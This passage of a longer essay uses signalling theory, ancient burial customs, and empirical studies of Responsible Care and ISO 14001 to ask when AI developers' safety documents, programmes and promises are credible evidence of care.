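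Selbitschka (2015), in *Miniature Tomb Figurines and Models in Pre-Imperial and Early Imperial China*, studies the earliest examples in detail and concludes that human figurines and model buildings began for two different reasons. They came together later, when more and more landowners wanted a whole private estate underground and not just a house. Scholars have generally placed both on a single path that ended with them replacing human sacrifice, a view that Selbitschka says they based largely on transmitted texts and scattered finds.

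The timing also counts against the usual story that model servants replaced sacrificed ones. *Reflection of the Things Found in the Tombs*, a student's summary of Selbitschka's paper, reports that he found human sacrifice and statuettes overlapped for nearly a thousand years. If the killing had stopped by the Han, an overlap of that length would have begun in Shang times. Falkenhausen, however, treats servant figurines as an innovation of the Warring States period, though the two may be counting different kinds of figure. Even on the shorter chronology, there was no clean replacement, because the women buried with Marquis Yi died in the same period that produced the clay and wooden servants.

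Selbitschka's argument allows for some kinds of substitution. According to the same summary, he asks whether victims and figurines had similar functions, and observes that the statuettes clearly represent servants, musicians, soldiers and so on. He doubts that figurines replaced victims rather suddenly and for moral reasons. Elsner (2020), in the *Introduction* to a book on ancient figurines, thinks the word *yong* may hint at substitution. He also warns against applying Western ideas about miniatures to this material, and names Selbitschka as an example. *Yong* did not have to be small, and the generals in the First Emperor's terracotta army may be larger than life. This criticism of the word "miniature" is fair, but it doesn't affect the dates.

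### Straw figures and wooden ones

Ancient Chinese writers did not describe figurines as a merciful reform. Elsner traces the early definition of *yong* to the *Mencius*. There Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, reports that Confucius cursed whoever first made *yong*, hoping the man would have no descendants, for making likenesses of people and using them in burials. In the *Li ji*, the ritual collection that also describes the untuned lutes, Confucius approves of straw figures but condemns *yong*, saying that making them comes close to using living people.

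The objection is to the wooden figure's likeness to a person. Cost doesn't explain the preference, since neither straw nor wood is expensive. Nobody could mistake a bundle of straw for a person, just as nobody could play a tune on the lute. On this view, a lifelike model servant gets mourners used to the idea that the dead may have people to wait on them, and the next family might sacrifice a real servant.

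This is nearly the reverse of the modern story. If Confucius's followers had believed that figurines ended the killing, they would have had good reason to praise whoever invented them, but they feared that figurines led towards it. Neither passage is good evidence for which custom came first, because both are moral arguments written down long after Confucius died. Mencius mentioned figurines only to argue, to a king whose people were starving, that if even an image of a person deserved a curse, letting real people starve was far worse. The passages do show that some educated people associated figurines with human victims.

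Little else of the substitution story holds up beyond that connection. In China, figurines gradually took over work in the tomb that sacrificed attendants had also done, and for a long time rulers could be buried with either or both. In Egypt, the sacrifices stopped, but courtiers were still buried around the king in ordinary graves. Servant figures appeared centuries later, for other owners and other purposes.

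Where a figurine did take a victim's place, the cheaper offering was better because nobody died for it. The Penn Museum team sees the First Dynasty killings as dramatic proof of how much power and prestige the kings had gained, and clay courtiers would have been much weaker proof. But the people in the graves lost their lives for that stronger proof, which benefited only the king and his heirs.

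## When does a display reveal what kind of sender is behind it?

The killings at Abydos were better proof of royal power than clay courtiers would have been, because far fewer people could have ordered them. Economists and biologists have stated this idea as an exact condition, although many of them long believed that waste itself made a display reliable.

### From wasted goods to wasted schooling

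Veblen (1902), in *Conspicuous Consumption*, argued that fine food, clothes and entertainments give a gentleman a good name because they are evidence of wealth. He thought the effect came from waste, since wasting time on leisure or goods on consumption shows that the owner can spare them. Poorer gentlemen whom a rich patron fed and supported were likewise "indices of his rank". Veblen also noticed that display matters more among strangers. People in a small community learn from gossip who is rich, but people in a city have little to go on except the goods they see. An outsider who reads an AI developer's safety documents is in much the same position as a stranger in the city.

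Veblen also observed that each class copies the one above it, and that even very poor households will put up with a lot of discomfort before they part with their last trinket. If poor families buy trinkets too, a trinket isn't good evidence of wealth. He did not work out exactly which displays poorer people would find worth copying.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) answers this question for employers and schooling. An employer can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half that, counting effort and time as well as money. Education doesn't make either group better at the job.

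Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will stay out of school if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, so *y*\* must be more than 1. The more productive workers will go if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, so *y*\* must be less than 2. If the employer requires 1.5 units, a less productive worker would end up with 0.5 by going to school and a more productive worker with 1.25, while either would get 1 by staying out. Because everyone acts out of self-interest, the employer is right to treat education as evidence of productivity. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because only one type of worker sends the signal.

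Any schooling requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the workers equally well. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the productive workers more, and the employer learns nothing new. Spence also found outcomes, which economists call pooling, where every worker gets the same schooling because employers would assume the worst about anyone without it. The schooling then "conveys no useful information", but any individual worker who skipped it would be worse off.

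Spence concluded that a signal keeps separating people only if it costs less for those who have the hidden trait. That alone isn't enough. If schools sold education only in blocks of one or three units, three units would cost even productive workers more than the resulting raise, and one unit would not set them apart. So a productive worker, or a careful AI developer, also needs an available display that sets them apart and costs them less than they gain from it.

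Spence's employer eventually learns from experience how productive a new worker is. People who trust an AI developer may find out very little until there is an accident or a leak, so they could believe for years that a document proves more than it does.

### The peacock's handicap

Biologists studied this problem in animals such as the peacock, whose tail seems to make survival harder. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that the tail attracts females because it is a handicap. He argued that a male that has survived with a huge tail has passed a test, so a female can be sure of his quality. Zahavi later extended this idea, which he called the Handicap Principle, to all animal signals and wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

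Penn and Számadó (2019) report in *The Handicap Principle* that the first mathematical models did not support the idea. A female who chose a handicapped male passed the handicap on to her offspring, and any advantage she gained soon disappeared. They also cite Richard Dawkins's objection that, by Zahavi's logic, evolution should favour males with only one leg and one eye.

Opinion changed in 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which honest signals evolve if each increase in the signal harms low-quality males more than high-quality males. Grafen said that this vindicated Zahavi, and most biologists agreed. Penn and Számadó disagree. In Grafen's model, each male displays only as much as his condition makes worthwhile, so he wastes nothing. Females can trust the display because it would have harmed a lower-quality male more, which is close to Spence's condition.

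Someone who believes that waste makes a display honest will be impressed by any large expense, while someone who follows Grafen's model will ask what the same display would have cost a worse sender.

### What free talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender who knows more than the receiver and sends a message before the receiver acts. Sending the message takes no money or effort, and the two sides want somewhat different things. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender, in effect, reports only the range in which the truth lies.

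Suppose, for example, that an AI model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows the figure. A regulator wants restrictions that match the danger, while the developer wants them 0.1 looser. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual restrictions and the ones it wants. The most informative honest report has two bands. The developer reports "low" if the danger is below 0.7 and "high" if it is above, and the regulator sets restrictions at the middle of the reported band, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose model is at 0.7 wants restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which report it makes. Developers on either side of that line do better by telling the truth. If the developer wanted restrictions 0.25 looser or more, the regulator would learn nothing from its reports.

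Talk alone works here because a developer with a more dangerous model also wants tighter restrictions, though not as tight as the regulator does. But careful and careless developers both want outsiders to trust them as much as possible, so both will say "we are careful," and outsiders can't use the statement to tell them apart. *Communication and Common Interest* argues that once lying is common, there is no point in listening, and then no point in talking either.

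### The separating condition, with numbers

A display separates careful developers from careless ones when outsiders' trust is worth more than the display costs a careful developer and less than it costs a careless one:

cost to the careful type < value of trust < cost to the careless type

Suppose trust is worth 10 to either type of sender, through extra customers, easier recruitment or gentler regulators. The table uses invented figures to show what each type gains from three displays if outsiders take them at face value.

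| Display | Cost to careful type | Cost to careless type | Careful type's gain | Careless type's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety document | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Pools |
| An expensive safety programme | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | Pools |
| A test regime | 6 | 14 | 4 | −4 | Separates |

For example, an outsider might think that four in ten developers are careful. Every developer has both the document and the programme, so seeing either one doesn't change that estimate, even though the programme costs eight times as much. Only careful developers adopt the test regime, so an outsider who sees a developer using it can be sure that the developer is careful. The regime might cost careless developers more because their models fail more of the tests and then have to be repaired or delayed.

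A display distinguishes the two types only if it costs one type less than trust is worth and the other type more. When trust is worth 10, both types would use a display that cost them 2 and 7, and neither would use one that cost them 12 and 20. If the value of trust rises to 15, a careless developer gains 1 from the test regime that used to keep it out. A display can therefore stop working because the market has grown, even if nobody has found a cheaper way to imitate it.

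Both types gain from the programme as long as outsiders believe it is evidence of care. Once outsiders realise that every developer has one, they should trust a developer with a programme only as much as the average developer. If four in ten developers are careful and the value of trust falls in proportion, the programme brings in 4 and costs 8, so developers should drop it. Even if outsiders gave no trust to a developer without a programme, it could last only if more than eight in ten were careful. On the same assumptions, the document could last as long as more than one in ten were careful. Displays that give outsiders no information are therefore more likely to persist when they are cheap.

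### Promises that a developer can break

So far the document has cost each type 1 and nothing more, but a promise can also bring its sender a penalty later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical studies of direct communication into two groups. In one, senders can withhold information but can't lie, because receivers can verify what they say. In the other, which Crawford and Sobel studied, senders can lie without penalty. A promise with a penalty falls between the two, since the sender can lie but may be penalized for it.

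Take a developer that has no intention of complying. It pays 1 to publish the promise and gains 10 in trust. With probability *p* somebody detects the breach, and the developer then loses *F* in fines, customers and reputation. Its expected gain is:

10 − 1 − *pF*

The developer expects no gain from a breach once the detection probability *p* is at least 9/*F*, which is 0.3 if *F* is 30. At that penalty, if outsiders detect only one breach in ten, the developer still expects to gain 6. A heavier penalty can make up for weaker detection, but a penalty below 9 can't deter the developer even if detection is certain. *F* is the loss the developer itself expects if caught. A company that thinks it will be bankrupt or untouchable by the time anyone finds out will estimate *F* much lower than a regulator would.

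Harsh penalties can also hurt careful developers. Suppose complying costs a careful developer 6 and leaves it a net gain of 3. If investigators wrongly accuse such developers one time in ten and the penalty is 30, the expected penalty is 3, which cancels the gain. Raising *F* works only if investigators rarely make mistakes.

*Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* describes a simple model in which only punishment keeps senders honest. Senders don't care about being truthful. Receivers don't remember past behaviour, but they are willing to punish anyone who has just deceived them. In general, signals become reliable if the punishment is harsh enough, and otherwise deception persists.

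Someone has to punish dishonest senders. Barker, Power and colleagues (2019) point out in *Content, cost, and context* that punishment can be costly for the punisher too, so each receiver may prefer to leave it to someone else. They add that when most senders are honest, researchers will rarely see punishment. A record without penalties could therefore mean either that every developer keeps its promises or that nobody is checking.

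Some biologists refuse to call this costly signalling, partly because an honest sender may bear almost no cost. Fraser (2011) argues in *Costly signalling theories* that signals kept honest by punishment do count. The name makes little difference to how we judge a promise. As with the test regime, the cost has to fall on the sender that lacks the trait.

Even a well-enforced promise may reveal little about the developer's type. Suppose keeping a promise costs a careful developer 1 and a careless one 3. With a detection probability of 0.3 and a penalty of 30, a careless developer expects to lose 9 by breaking the promise and only 3 by keeping it. Both types will publish the promise and keep it. An outsider can rely on it but doesn't learn which type made it.

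That may be enough for a regulator who wants one particular thing done. It is less useful for predicting how the developer will handle a danger the promise doesn't mention. For that, the promise must also be expensive for a careless developer to keep, which in this example means it would have to cost a careless developer at least 9 and a careful one less than 9. A promise to test models "where appropriate" fails this condition whatever the penalty, because a careless developer can keep it for almost nothing.

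### Honest displays that cost little or nothing

In the examples so far, careful developers always give something up to make their displays. Critics of the Handicap Principle have shown that a display can be reliable without this sacrifice. Cronk (2005), in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, distinguishes the cost of getting a message across from the cost of making it believable. Singing from a high perch involves the first kind, and a loud song may take a lot of energy without being harder for a weak bird to fake. Other signals are reliable because people without the trait can't produce them. Cronk's example is speaking a dialect fluently with the right accent, which takes a native speaker no effort but is extremely hard for an outsider.

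Barker and colleagues list other reasons why honest signals can take few resources to send. Teammates can wear matching shirts because none of them has a reason to mislead the others. People who deal with each other repeatedly can challenge a bluff. A hungry chick can beg honestly because it gains more from food than a chick that has already eaten.

The hungry chick shows that senders can also differ in what they gain from a signal, which the worked example left out. In *Turtle hunting and tombstone opening*, Smith and Bliege Bird (2000) state the condition that the signal must either cost a worse sender more or benefit it less. If trust were worth 10 to a careful developer and only 4 to a careless one, the programme that costs both of them 8 would separate them after all. It's hard to say whether trust is worth less to careless AI developers. They might lose it again at the first accident,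 but they also have more to gain from keeping regulators away.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give the most general version of the criticism. They worked out which cost functions keep signals honest in a broad class of models and found that the cost honest senders incur has no effect on whether honesty is stable. That cost can be zero or even negative, in which case the display benefits the sender however the receiver responds. A test regime that saved a careful developer 2 by catching faults early, and cost a careless one 14, would separate them just as well as a regime that cost the careful developer 6. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, also attribute honesty to the potential cost of cheating, which an honest sender never incurs.

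So an outsider can learn little from how much a developer has spent. It is more useful to ask how much the same display would have cost a developer that had not done the work. It might have cost a large sum, or no amount of money might have been enough.

Rosenstock's framework covers both answers. She uses the term "beneficence signaling" for all the ways AI developers can express that their technology and the way they develop it are good for society. Her claim that cost and difficulty of faking serve the same function draws on a mathematical model she built with Cailin O'Connor. The players meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. After cheating, a player can apologise as a sign that it will cooperate in future. Cooperation could evolve if apologies were costly or hard to fake, and one could make up for the other.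 It also required that the same players meet enough times and that some accept an apology despite the risk.

The worked example gives the same result. A display that nobody can fake is one that costs the careless type more than trust could ever be worth. In practice, though, a display that can't be faked and one that is too expensive to fake can look different to an outsider. Outsiders mostly don't know a developer's costs, and a given cost matters less to a rich company than to a poor one. But an outsider can sometimes find out whether a display can be faked by trying to fake it, without seeing the company's accounts.

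Rosenstock is also wary of asking companies for commitments. Every company wants the benefits of making one without having to follow through. She suggests also looking at what companies reveal in their ordinary work, and at practices such as letting auditors in.

### Which trait does the display reveal?

A display reveals whatever trait lets the sender bear its cost, which may not be the trait the receiver wants to know about. Barker and colleagues explain why the cost has to differ between senders with the example of a 100-dollar donation to charity, which is a serious sacrifice for a poor person and almost nothing for a rich one. But onlookers may take a large gift as a sign of generosity when its size mostly shows how much money the giver has. Spence made a similar point about schooling, which can be a signal for some jobs and not for others because its cost may be related to one ability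 and unrelated to another.

A rich grave reveals the wealth of whoever paid for it, usually the heirs. It doesn't show that they loved the dead person or that he ruled well. Retainer sacrifice reveals power over other people's lives. A merchant might have been rich enough to buy the grave goods at Abydos without having the power to have retainers killed.

Large safety budgets may have the same problem. Suppose a safety programme costs a rich company the equivalent of 3, because it can easily spare the money, and costs a small company 12. If trust is worth 10, every rich company will run the programme and no small one will, whether or not they are careful. The programme then shows an outsider only that the company is rich. Comparing safety budgets with total spending helps, but a careless company with money to spare could still spend a large share on safety. Wealth gives less of an advantage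 when the cost grows with the company's size, as when a developer gives up a month of sales.

The same display can also mean different things to different audiences. Barker and colleagues describe the potlatch of the Tlingit people of southeast Alaska, a feast at which the hosts gave away huge amounts of food and gifts and destroyed some of their property. Guests could read it as a sign of the host's status, but it may also have been a message about his clan and its right to sacred objects, and rival hosts were watching too. Similarly, a safety team that reassures regulators might interest investors mainly as a sign that the company has plenty of cash.

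### Turtles, tombs and archaeologists

The best evidence that funeral displays can work as signals comes from Smith and Bliege Bird's study of a living community, the Meriam of Mer, an island in Australia's Torres Strait. The permanent tombstone, an elaborate structure of granite, tile and concrete, is ready two to five years after a death, and the family later unveils it at a public feast. From roughly May to October, men supply these feasts with turtle. They take motorboats to reefs 16 to 20 kilometres from the island, chase the turtles and jump into the sea to catch them. One turtle yields about 50 kilograms of food. The hunters risk injury and spend hours at sea but receive no payment and no special share of the meat.

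Smith and Bliege Bird think these men are showing their strength, skill and leadership to a large audience. How people get and share turtles during the rest of the year supports this. From November to April, turtles come ashore to lay eggs, and women, children and older men can collect them safely. More than half of the turtles from those months go as uncooked meat to four or five households. In the hunting season, nobody catches turtles solely for private use. Only a capable crew can catch a turtle at sea, so a catch is better evidence of ability than a turtle collected on the beach. A simpler possible explanation is that people save an expensive food for important occasions.

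Researchers can check an explanation like this by finding out who hunts well and how other islanders treat them, but they may still disagree. Barker and colleagues describe a long argument over the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Some anthropologists think Hadza men hunt big game to show off their skill. Others reply that the men hunt to feed their families, or that luck affects the catch too much for it to reveal skill.

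Archaeologists have less evidence to work with. According to Quinn's *Costly Signaling Theory in Archaeology* (2019), they had been using the theory for about two decades to explain seemingly wasteful behaviour and extravagant displays, despite "persistent doubts" about how much it explains. Early examples included monumental buildings and expensive public rituals.

One reason for doubt is how researchers choose their cases. Cronk warns that picking a behaviour because it looks costly biases the evidence in favour of costly signalling. He and his colleagues chose to study cosmetics because so many people use them. Their early findings were that most women neither try to deceive anyone with make-up nor succeed in doing so, and they hypothesise that most use it to be noticed and remembered. Cronk adds that women can spend a lot of time and money on make-up, but that these costs are not related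 to their underlying qualities as costly signalling theory predicts. Barker and colleagues make the same complaint about what they call a "costs-first" approach. Archaeologists are especially prone to this problem because gold and large tombs last for thousands of years, while an accent or a song leaves no trace.

To show that a grave was a signal of wealth, an archaeologist would need evidence that poorer families could not match it, that people saw what went into it, and that they treated the heirs differently afterwards. Comparing tombs can help with the first, and reports of the funeral, where they exist, may help with the second. Evidence for the third is usually unavailable, because excavators find the objects but no record of how onlookers reacted. Without that evidence, a rich tomb is consistent both with signalling and with the family believing that the dead needed those things.

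Replicas in rich tombs are harder to explain with the theory. People much poorer than Yuya and Thuya could have had painted wooden vases made, so anyone at the funeral would have learned more about the family's wealth from the chariot and the gilded coffins. If the vases had a purpose, such as supplying the dead, it probably did not depend on their cost.

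## What happens to a signal when cheap copies spread?

In the examples so far, either every careless developer used a display or none did. In practice, usually only some careless senders copy a display, so an outsider who sees it has to estimate how likely the sender is to be careful.

### The dilution formula

Suppose that a share *q* of all senders is careful and that every careful sender uses the display. A fraction *m* of the careless senders copies it. The chance that a sender with the display is careful is then:

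*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*)

The top of the fraction is the careful senders, and the bottom is everyone with the display. If three in ten senders are careful, *q* is 0.3 and the chance falls like this:

| Fraction of careless senders who copy | Chance that a sender with the display is careful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

The first copies weaken the display as evidence the most. When the share of careless senders who copy it rises from none to one in ten, the chance that a sender showing it is careful drops by 19 percentage points. When the share rises from nine in ten to all of them, the chance drops by only about 2, because the display has already lost most of its value as evidence.

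Every careful sender has the display, so a sender without it is still certain to be careless. This gives careless senders who lack the display a strong reason to copy it. Rosenstock lists a related problem, gamification, in which people's knowledge that a signal earns rewards can weaken the link between the signal and what it is supposed to mean.

The formula assumes that all careful senders take part, which may be wrong. Suppose an outsider believes that 30% of developers are careful, that only 40% of those sign a pledge because the rest see no need to, and that 60% of careless developers sign it for protection. The chance that a signatory is careful is then 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.42), or about 22%, so a signature should slightly reduce the outsider's trust.

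Counting safety frameworks is a poor way to judge how well they indicate that a developer is careful. The AI developers that published their first framework in 2025 could be careful, careless or a mixture. Frameworks became weaker evidence of care only if enough of these developers were careless.

### Why copying can stop partway

As more careless developers copy a display, the reward for copying it falls. Suppose again that trust is worth 10 to a developer whom outsiders are certain is careful, and proportionately less as their confidence falls. If the display costs a careless developer 6, copies will spread until the display earns only 6. With *q* at 0.3, that happens when about 29 per cent of careless developers have copied it and the chance that a user is careful has fallen to 0.6, so another copier would lose money. Outsiders can still learn something from the display, even though four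 in ten of the developers using it are careless.

If copying costs less than 3, every careless developer copies, because the display still earns 3 when they all have it. The safety document in the earlier example cost 1, so they would all copy it.

A signal can survive many copies. In Batesian mimicry, which the nineteenth-century naturalist Henry Walter Bates described in Amazonian butterflies, harmless animals look like poisonous ones. Suppose a bird gains 1 by eating a harmless frog and loses 10 by eating a poisonous one. It should leave brightly coloured frogs alone as long as more than one in eleven of them is poisonous. The mimics can therefore outnumber the poisonous frogs by almost ten to one before the colours stop protecting both kinds. If the poison made the bird only slightly ill, a loss of 1, the colours would stop working once mimics were in the majority.

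The bird keeps respecting the signal because it risks more by ignoring it, but a regulator risks more by believing a safety document. Suppose the regulator loses 1 unit by inspecting a developer and 10 by trusting a careless one. It should then skip the inspection only if at least nine in ten developers with the document are careful. If 30% of all developers are careful (*q* = 0.3), the share among those with the document falls below nine in ten once about one in twenty careless developers has copied it, a level of copying that would hardly affect a poisonous frog.

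### What the copied do next

Senders whose display has lost its value can move to a more expensive one or give it up.

Switching to a more expensive display works only if careless senders wouldn't profit from copying it. Honest senders also have to spend more, although they didn't cause the problem. The silver vessels from Kokla may be an ancient example of such a switch, if Aulsebrook is right that their owners were outdoing people who had tinned clay vessels.

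In 1988 the economists Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro analysed a modern version in *Foreign Counterfeiting of Status Goods*. In their model, buyers know that the handbag or watch is fake, but they want the label's prestige without paying for the quality that normally comes with it. As fakes spread, the label confers less prestige, so people who bought the genuine article lose something even though nobody deceived them. A developer that has paid for months of testing is in a similar position when its competitors publish the same sentence about testing.

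Other senders abandon the display. *The Historical Dimension in Mortuary Expressions of Status and Sentiment* (Cannon, Bartel and colleagues, 1989) discusses Aubrey Cannon's argument that funeral display moves in cycles. Leading families compete with more and more elaborate burials until people of lower rank have them too, and then turn to plainer ones. If so, an archaeologist can't assume that a plain grave belonged to a poor family. It may have belonged to a rich family that was among the first to give up elaborate burials.

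Chinese ritual vessels fit this pattern only in part. According to Falkenhausen, families before the eighth century BC generally buried either usable vessels or no ritual vessels. By the Warring States period, mingqi versions were appearing in the tombs of commoners as well as the ranked elite. The mere presence of a set of ritual vessels in a tomb was therefore much weaker evidence of rank than it had been.

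But the people at the very top went on burying splendid bronzes and did not have to invent something new. A clay tripod did not make a bronze one any less impressive. Falkenhausen also connects the spread of mingqi with new religious ideas about the dead, not with commoners trying to look like nobles. Some of the earliest mingqi come from the tombs of very high-ranking people, who had them alongside usable vessels, apparently as allusions to obsolete rituals. Onlookers could tell the copies from the originals, and copies dilute a signal only if onlookers can't see the difference or no longer care about it.

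### Adopting a standard on paper

Outsiders find it harder to recognise a copy when the original is a way of running a company. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for why organisations adopt rules they don't follow. Governments, customers and professional bodies expect a respectable organisation to have certain departments, policies and procedures, and one that lacks them looks negligent. But the procedures may interfere with the work or conflict with one another. Managers can deal with this by keeping the official procedures, letting staff work as they need to, and avoiding close inspection of the difference. This is called decoupling, and it can last for years because it solves a problem for everyone inside the organisation.

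Decoupling makes copying easier than the formula implies. In the formula, a careless developer decides to imitate a careful one, but a decoupled company may have adopted its policy sincerely. King and Lenox apply Meyer and Rowan's idea this way in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), writing that a firm may adopt the outward form of a standard without changing its behaviour, whether through deliberate deception or naivety.

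King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of that industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at the worst firm hurt all of them. In October 1989 the main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

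The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes set no limits on how much firms could pollute. One code required continuing reductions in waste without giving a figure, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never had.

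King and Lenox warned that such a programme could become a "smoke screen". Without a shared code, firms would respond to public pressure in slightly different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once all the firms adopt the same code, they look alike. A common standard can therefore do more damage than a worthless document alone, because it replaces responses that might have been informative.

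### What the factories released

To find out whether members behaved differently, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions reported by American factories. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each facility's yearly emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far the reported figure was above or below the prediction.

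Firms were more likely to join if they polluted more than their size and business would predict, were large or well known, or operated in the dirtier branches of the industry. From 1990 to 1996, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test has limited power because it can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that membership didn't help than that it did harm.

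The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make members look dirtier than they were. Despite the findings, Georgia-Pacific, a member, still considered the programme effective, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

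*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study with more years of data, reached a harsher conclusion. It covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of membership from differences between firms that chose to join and those that didn't. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. All the plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress.

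The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that over the same years membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members shrank the estimate to 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents.

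The two results are compatible because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and stops production, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people living nearby. Members so had stronger private reasons to follow the programme's advice on safety than its advice on pollution. King and Lenox had expected a trade association to be good at spreading practices that also benefit the firms themselves. An outsider who treated membership as a signal of general responsibility would have been partly right about accidents and wrong about pollution.

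### Certified to ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management that first appeared in 1996. To certify a firm, an outside auditor confirms that it has an environmental policy, objectives, and procedures for meeting them. The standard doesn't limit the firm's emissions, so a dirty factory can hold a valid certificate.

Many certified firms do little with the standard. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a paper on firms in Greece, gives symbolic adoption as the reason certification has not consistently led to environmental improvements. According to the paper, outside pressure also affects how far a firm puts the standard into practice, but more pressure may not always bring a proportionate response.

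A certificate alone is weak evidence of a facility's environmental performance. In comparisons of paperwork with practice, certified facilities as a group did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones. Those that had implemented the standard thoroughly did perform better, but those that had implemented it poorly were no better than facilities without a certificate. Customers could not tell from the certificate how well a facility had implemented the standard.

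Some customers check more than the certificate. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply with the standard based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, the penalties they expected and their own capabilities. A certificate was therefore better evidence of compliance when the firm's customers were checking.

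Other researchers have linked certification to better performance. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash analysed about 3,700 American facilities and concluded that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. They suspect that the standard works because it is open to most firms and focuses on management systems, which benefit the firm while addressing the root causes of violations. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, also reports that members pollute less on average. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (2019), Nemati, Zheng and Hu studied American makers of transport equipment and found that encouraging large firms to adopt the standard might be an effective way to reduce toxic releases.

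The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. Violations of environmental law include missed deadlines and incomplete records, which better procedures should reduce directly. Cutting emissions may require new equipment or a different production process. This can't explain all of the disagreement, since Prakash and Potoski found lower pollution too.

### Audits, sanctions and who joins

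ISO 14001 had outside auditors from the start and Responsible Care did not, so auditing is an obvious explanation for ISO 14001's better results. That explanation could be tested from 2005, when Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, began requiring members to get third-party certification.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of the new certification requirement on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a small effect, but their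 results count against the idea that an outside audit is enough to make a paper standard effective. An auditor can confirm that a company has a plan for reducing pollution without confirming that pollution fell.

King himself was more hopeful. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he cites a government report that said his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care fulfil its promise. He names outside checks as one feature of successful programmes, but he puts coercion first, either from campaigning organisations or through the threat of government regulation.

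The American nuclear industry had that kind of coercion. After the accident at Three Mile Island, power companies formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards for its members and assesses their plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. A member that ignored the institute therefore risked having a plant shut down. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Sanctions may not fully explain this success, because the industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry and regulation limited competition between them.

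The remaining difference is which firms join. A government designing a programme wants to know whether joining makes a firm better, but a customer needs to know only whether members are better than other firms. A certificate that changed nobody's behaviour would still be useful to the customer if mainly clean firms applied for it. Statistical methods that remove the effect of self-selection answer the government's question but also remove some of the information the customer needs.

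Responsible Care membership was a poor way for customers to identify cleaner firms. Dirty firms had more to gain from joining, because membership worked as insurance. After an accident or in a lawsuit, a member could argue that it had followed the industry's accepted practice, and the heaviest polluters were the most likely to need that argument. This is the case in which careless senders want the display more than careful ones do. Membership was a modest sign that a firm worked in one of the dirtier branches of the industry, with a correlation of 0.27. Its correlation with relative emissions, which allow for a factory's size and line of business, was only 0.079. For a customer choosing between two similar firms, membership was therefore very weak evidence, and it slightly favored the non-member.

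## What do safety measures cost an AI developer?

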